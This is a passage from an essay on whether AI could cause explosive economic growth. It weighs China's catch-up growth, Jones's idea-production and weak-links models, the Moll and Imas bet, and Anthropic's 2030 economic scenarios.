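Much of the rest would have to be invented, and inventing often involves building. Besiroglu said that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the solar panel of 2025, because the design improved as companies built panels and learned from them. Erdil gave the example of Thomas Edison, who spent a long time trying out filaments for the light bulb. American homes had no electricity in 1880, so Edison also had to build power stations and lines before people could use the bulb at home. A century later, a Chinese factory manager could buy light bulbs. Even China's convergence rate may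 be too optimistic for the part of AI's potential that depends on invention.

A gap also doesn't guarantee growth, as Cowen's example of clean water in sub-Saharan Africa shows. He told Patel that rich countries were in a similar position with AI, "but along other variables". The example supports his argument better than China does, because the method is old and the benefit is obvious, yet the gap remains. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats the convergence rate as fixed, whereas China's reforms kept changing how fast it could catch up. The formula implies 9 extra points of growth for China in 1978 and 3 in 2023, with the fastest growth at the very start. But Erdil chose the late 1990s and the 2000s as the best picture of what very fast growth is like.

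In *You Better Mechanize* (2025), Mowshowitz answers examples like the water by arguing that good reasoning may be the only thing that ever removes a bottleneck, since people have to think to improve a supply chain or anything else. This goes too far. Cheap AI engineers could plan a water system and track its repairs, which would help a great deal where trained staff are scarce, but they could not make a government pay for the pipes. Erdil takes such obstacles more seriously. He considers regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth, and did not think it unreasonable to put a 10 or 20% chance on worldwide rules slowing AI enough to prevent it.

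Developers can copy AI workers, which gives AI one large advantage over China. Every Chinese engineer had to go through school and then learn the job, and a factory that wanted a second excellent team had to find and train one. A developer can train an AI system once and run as many copies as the available chips allow, each with everything the original learned on the job. Patel thought this was among the most underrated facts about a future with AI, and said that when he hired people, finding the right skills mattered far more than the salary. Copying removes the years of training from catch-up, and could push the convergence rate well above China's in work that needs little besides skill. The gain would be smaller in construction or manufacturing, because copies of the best engineer would still need a site, materials and power.

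## Could AI speed up growth at the frontier?

Without the China comparison, the case for explosive growth rests on economic theory and on what AI has done so far. Frontier growth depends on new ideas, and the number of people who can look for them is limited. If AI could do research too, the number of researchers might grow enormously.

### More researchers, more ideas

Chad Jones, a Stanford economist, set out the standard version of this theory in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it as a starting point for studying AI research. Rearranged to give a growth rate, the equation is:

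growth of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. Lambda (λ) is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Beta (β) is above zero, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

The economist Phil Trammell, in an interview with Epoch AI, cited a 2020 study of how fast this happens. Over the past century, research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity, so β in the equation is about three times λ. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, and the number of researchers rises tenfold overnight. Technology at first improves ten times as fast. But the easier ideas run out sooner, so growth gradually falls back to its old rate, and technology ends up about 2.2 times as good as it would otherwise have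 been.

For growth to stay high, research effort has to keep growing. If technology is to improve by 10% a year, research effort has to grow by 33% a year. Human researchers could never sustain that, but AI researchers might. If their number doubled every year, as Besiroglu thought possible for AI workers in general, technology would improve by 26% a year.

More efficient AI could also do more research on the same chips. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles the effective number of AI researchers, progress keeps accelerating on its own. In Tadepalli's model, which holds hardware and human staff fixed, AI research met this condition in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out one obvious obstacle, a shortage of computing power for experiments. It also covers only progress in AI, which is just one input to GDP.

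Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made the wider argument two years before their interview with Patel. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out growth about ten times as fast as today's. A reader could accept that conclusion and still think such growth won't happen.

In their conversation, Patel used Jones's work to put the argument about researchers to Cowen, who rejected it as a one-factor model. His complaint is partly fair, because in the equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Trammell has a similar doubt about speed. However many engineers a factory brought in, they could improve its assembly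 line only so much in five minutes.

Trammell doesn't think this always makes the equation too optimistic. Large research teams work badly partly because people are slow to share what they know. AI could avoid that problem with bigger minds that hold a whole project at once, and then the equation would predict too little growth.

### Weak links

Economists account for the other factors more systematically by treating production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, and asking what happens when machines take over some of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combined this approach with Baumol's cost disease and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady rate. The same limit can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research,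 because research has its own slow tasks.

Chad Jones now calls these slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix.

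The essay appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. It includes a simple model with one easy task and one hard task, in which a shortage of either holds back the total. Suppose each accounts for half of the economy:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ easy + 0.5 ÷ hard)

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. If AI does ten times as much of the easy task, output rises to 1.82. A hundred times as much gives 1.98, and an unlimited amount gives exactly 2. According to Jones, unlimited output of the easy tasks multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s), where s is those tasks' initial share of the economy, which is half in this example. If s were 90%, output would rise tenfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

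Spending also shifts away from the easy task. Once AI does ten times as much of it, the task's share of the economy falls from 50% to 9% because it has become so cheap. Software is a smaller example of the same effect. It makes up about 2% of American GDP, and Jones told a Stanford reunion in May 2026 that an infinite amount of it would make the country only 2% richer.

The doubling in the example is less discouraging for believers in fast growth than it looks, because it assumes that everyone who did the easy task stops contributing. If they all moved to the hard task and did it equally well, output would quadruple. The speed of the doubling matters even more. A doubling over thirty years adds a little over 2 percentage points to annual growth, but a doubling within ten years adds about 7, which would raise US growth to roughly 9%. Until the next task is automated, weak links limit how much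 richer automation can make an economy, but not how quickly those gains arrive.

The result also depends on whether plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues describe, it can, and more automation permanently raises the growth rate. That model fits history poorly, because growth did not keep rising as machines took over more work. The historical record favours the weak-link view, in which scarce tasks hold back growth, but nobody has observed an economy in which machines can do most of the thinking.

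Anthropic, a leading AI company, approached Jones about a job after he had finished the essay and it was in proof. He took leave from Stanford and joined Anthropic as a paid employee on 30 June 2026. When he argued that AI's benefits will arrive slowly, he did not yet work for the company.

### How slow is slow?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put weak links into a full model of the economy and fitted it to US data. They found that machines had improved at least five percentage points a year faster than everything else, so moving tasks from people to machines was the main source of progress. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, almost none of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would have happened.

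They then ran the model forward, with AI continuing the automation seen in the past. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year in every version, and in one version income becomes infinite in finite time. But by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19% higher. For the first 75 years it hardly matters whether the economy eventually automates everything or leaves a few tasks to people forever.

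These numbers are shaky. The January 2026 draft has a warning on its first page that they will change, largely because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks each industry had automated. The results depend even more on the assumption that AI will resemble earlier automation. Jones has also simulated a future in which Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, applies to every kind of machine. Growth in that simulation reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak. Bayesian Investor's own forecast is at least 30% by then. So the same theory can produce growth faster than China's in the world's leading economy, if machines improve fast enough.

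Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives even higher figures. In GATE, Epoch's model of AI and the economy, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. This can be consistent with weak links. In the example above, automating 30% of tasks and moving the workers to the rest would double output. If that took four years, growth would average about 19% a year before counting any other progress. Growth would then slow unless AI automated more tasks.

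Trammell thinks all models of this kind, including the ones that predict fast growth, can predict AI's effects too early and make them look too gradual. Suppose someone has to write an email explaining an idea and then discuss it on a video call. AI might write a better email, but the person would then have to learn its contents before the call, and might save no time. A model that counts tasks would still count half the job as automated. Once AI could do the call as well, the whole saving would arrive at once.

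*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between AI researchers and economists to weak links. Consistent with this, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

### Five assumptions and a bet

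Moll and Imas are enthusiastic about AI and believe that an explosion in its abilities has already begun. Yet they consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for annual economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%. They disagree with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15%, and with an Anthropic researcher who advised people to plan for repeated doublings of the economy in the 2030s. They read the researcher's advice as a forecast of 100% growth a year.

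In their view, double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

A list like this almost automatically makes fast growth look improbable, because five independent assumptions with a 60% chance each would all hold only 8% of the time. These assumptions are not independent, since AI able to automate the whole economy could probably automate much of research too. The last one also seems unnecessary for a temporary boom, since an economy that automated half its tasks in a decade could approach double-digit growth without any explosion in technology. The second is harder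 to dismiss, because if weak links limit output, spending should move away from whatever AI makes cheap.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast they will get there. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds like a lot. Making them ten times as rich in that time would take growth of 16.6% a year. This comparison is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it can also mislead. In 1978, few people would have found it plausible that China's economy would grow 9% a year for 15 years, more than tripling in size.

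They have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is cautious, since they would still win if growth reached 12%, a rate that would contradict their article.

### Anthropic's scenarios

On the day Moll and Imas published their article, Anthropic released *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030. It treats every job as a bundle of tasks and lets readers enter their own expectations about AI. The three main scenarios have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Anthropic gives them no probabilities and says they are not forecasts, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic推演AI到2030年三种经济情景* (2026) reported.

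*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the size of the economy in each scenario, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026. Those figures imply the following average growth rates.

| Scenario | Growth rate Anthropic gives | GDP in January 2030 | Average yearly growth, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | $33.6 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest | 2.4% | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% |
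| Substantial | 5.4% | $36.3 trillion | 4.1% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | $44.4 trillion | 9.4% |

The two higher rates probably describe growth near the end of the period. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies don't use it everywhere they could. In the extreme scenario, it does nearly all knowledge work by itself and better than people. Bao (2026) writes in *Anthropic又发文* that this usually requires self-improving AI and rapid adoption. The extreme scenario therefore assumes much of what Moll and Imas doubt.

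In a December 2026 article for the Bennett School of Public Policy, the economist Diane Coyle compares the extreme scenario with China's boom. The comparison works better for the four-year average of 9.4%, which is close to China's average since 1978, than for the 15.4%. It also makes Anthropic's description of such growth as "faster than anything in economic history" look exaggerated, unless it refers only to leading economies. The extreme scenario comes with 12% unemployment, and 18% among people who do cognitive work, whereas China's boom moved workers into more productive jobs.

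Coyle doubts that AI alone can drive growth, because economic value depends on what people want. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, and electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way as people spend more on things like human relationships and handmade goods. This falling share, as in the weak-links example, is a good reason to expect a boom to fade. It is a weaker reason to expect no boom, because we can't infer much from electricity's small share today about how much growth it brought while factories and homes were adopting it.

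### What AI has discovered

AI is already finding new ideas, so it can add to R in the equation. The catch-up objection would be much stronger if AI could only repeat what people already knew. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that AI's abilities are exploding.

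But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof needs no laboratory or patients and a computer can check it. A new drug still needs clinical trials, and most of the ideas that make a country richer also have to be tested in the real world. The discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can innovate, but weaker evidence about how quickly innovations will change what an economy produces.

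Inventing better ways to train AI matters more for a self-sustaining acceleration. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, two models failed to match a training method that people had recently developed. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already run its own research, although the test covered only one kind of task and the models are changing quickly. Jones cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software projects that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time a person would need for these projects rose from nine seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes by June 2024 and 12 hours by the middle of 2026. Someone still has to check the work of a system that fails half the time, and that checking is itself a weak link.

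### What growth figures can show

Official statistics can test the extreme scenario fairly soon. In that scenario, the American economy would be about 32% bigger in January 2030 than it would have been without AI, a gap too large to miss. In the modest scenario, it would be only 1.6% bigger. That is about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, roughly the half point that Cowen expects, and an ordinary recession or recovery could hide it.

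A rise in GDP might also come from building data centres, which adds to GDP immediately, whether or not the AI inside them ever makes anyone more productive. Faster TFP growth would be better evidence, but TFP growth also rises and falls with the business cycle.

Steady growth of 2% would be just as hard to interpret. Jones suggests that past growth might have slowed without inventions such as electricity and the internet, because ideas were getting harder to find. AI could likewise be keeping growth well above what it would otherwise be, even if the rate stays at 2%. It may also be too early to see AI's effect on growth. Factories had to reorganise, and sometimes move, before they gained much from electric motors.
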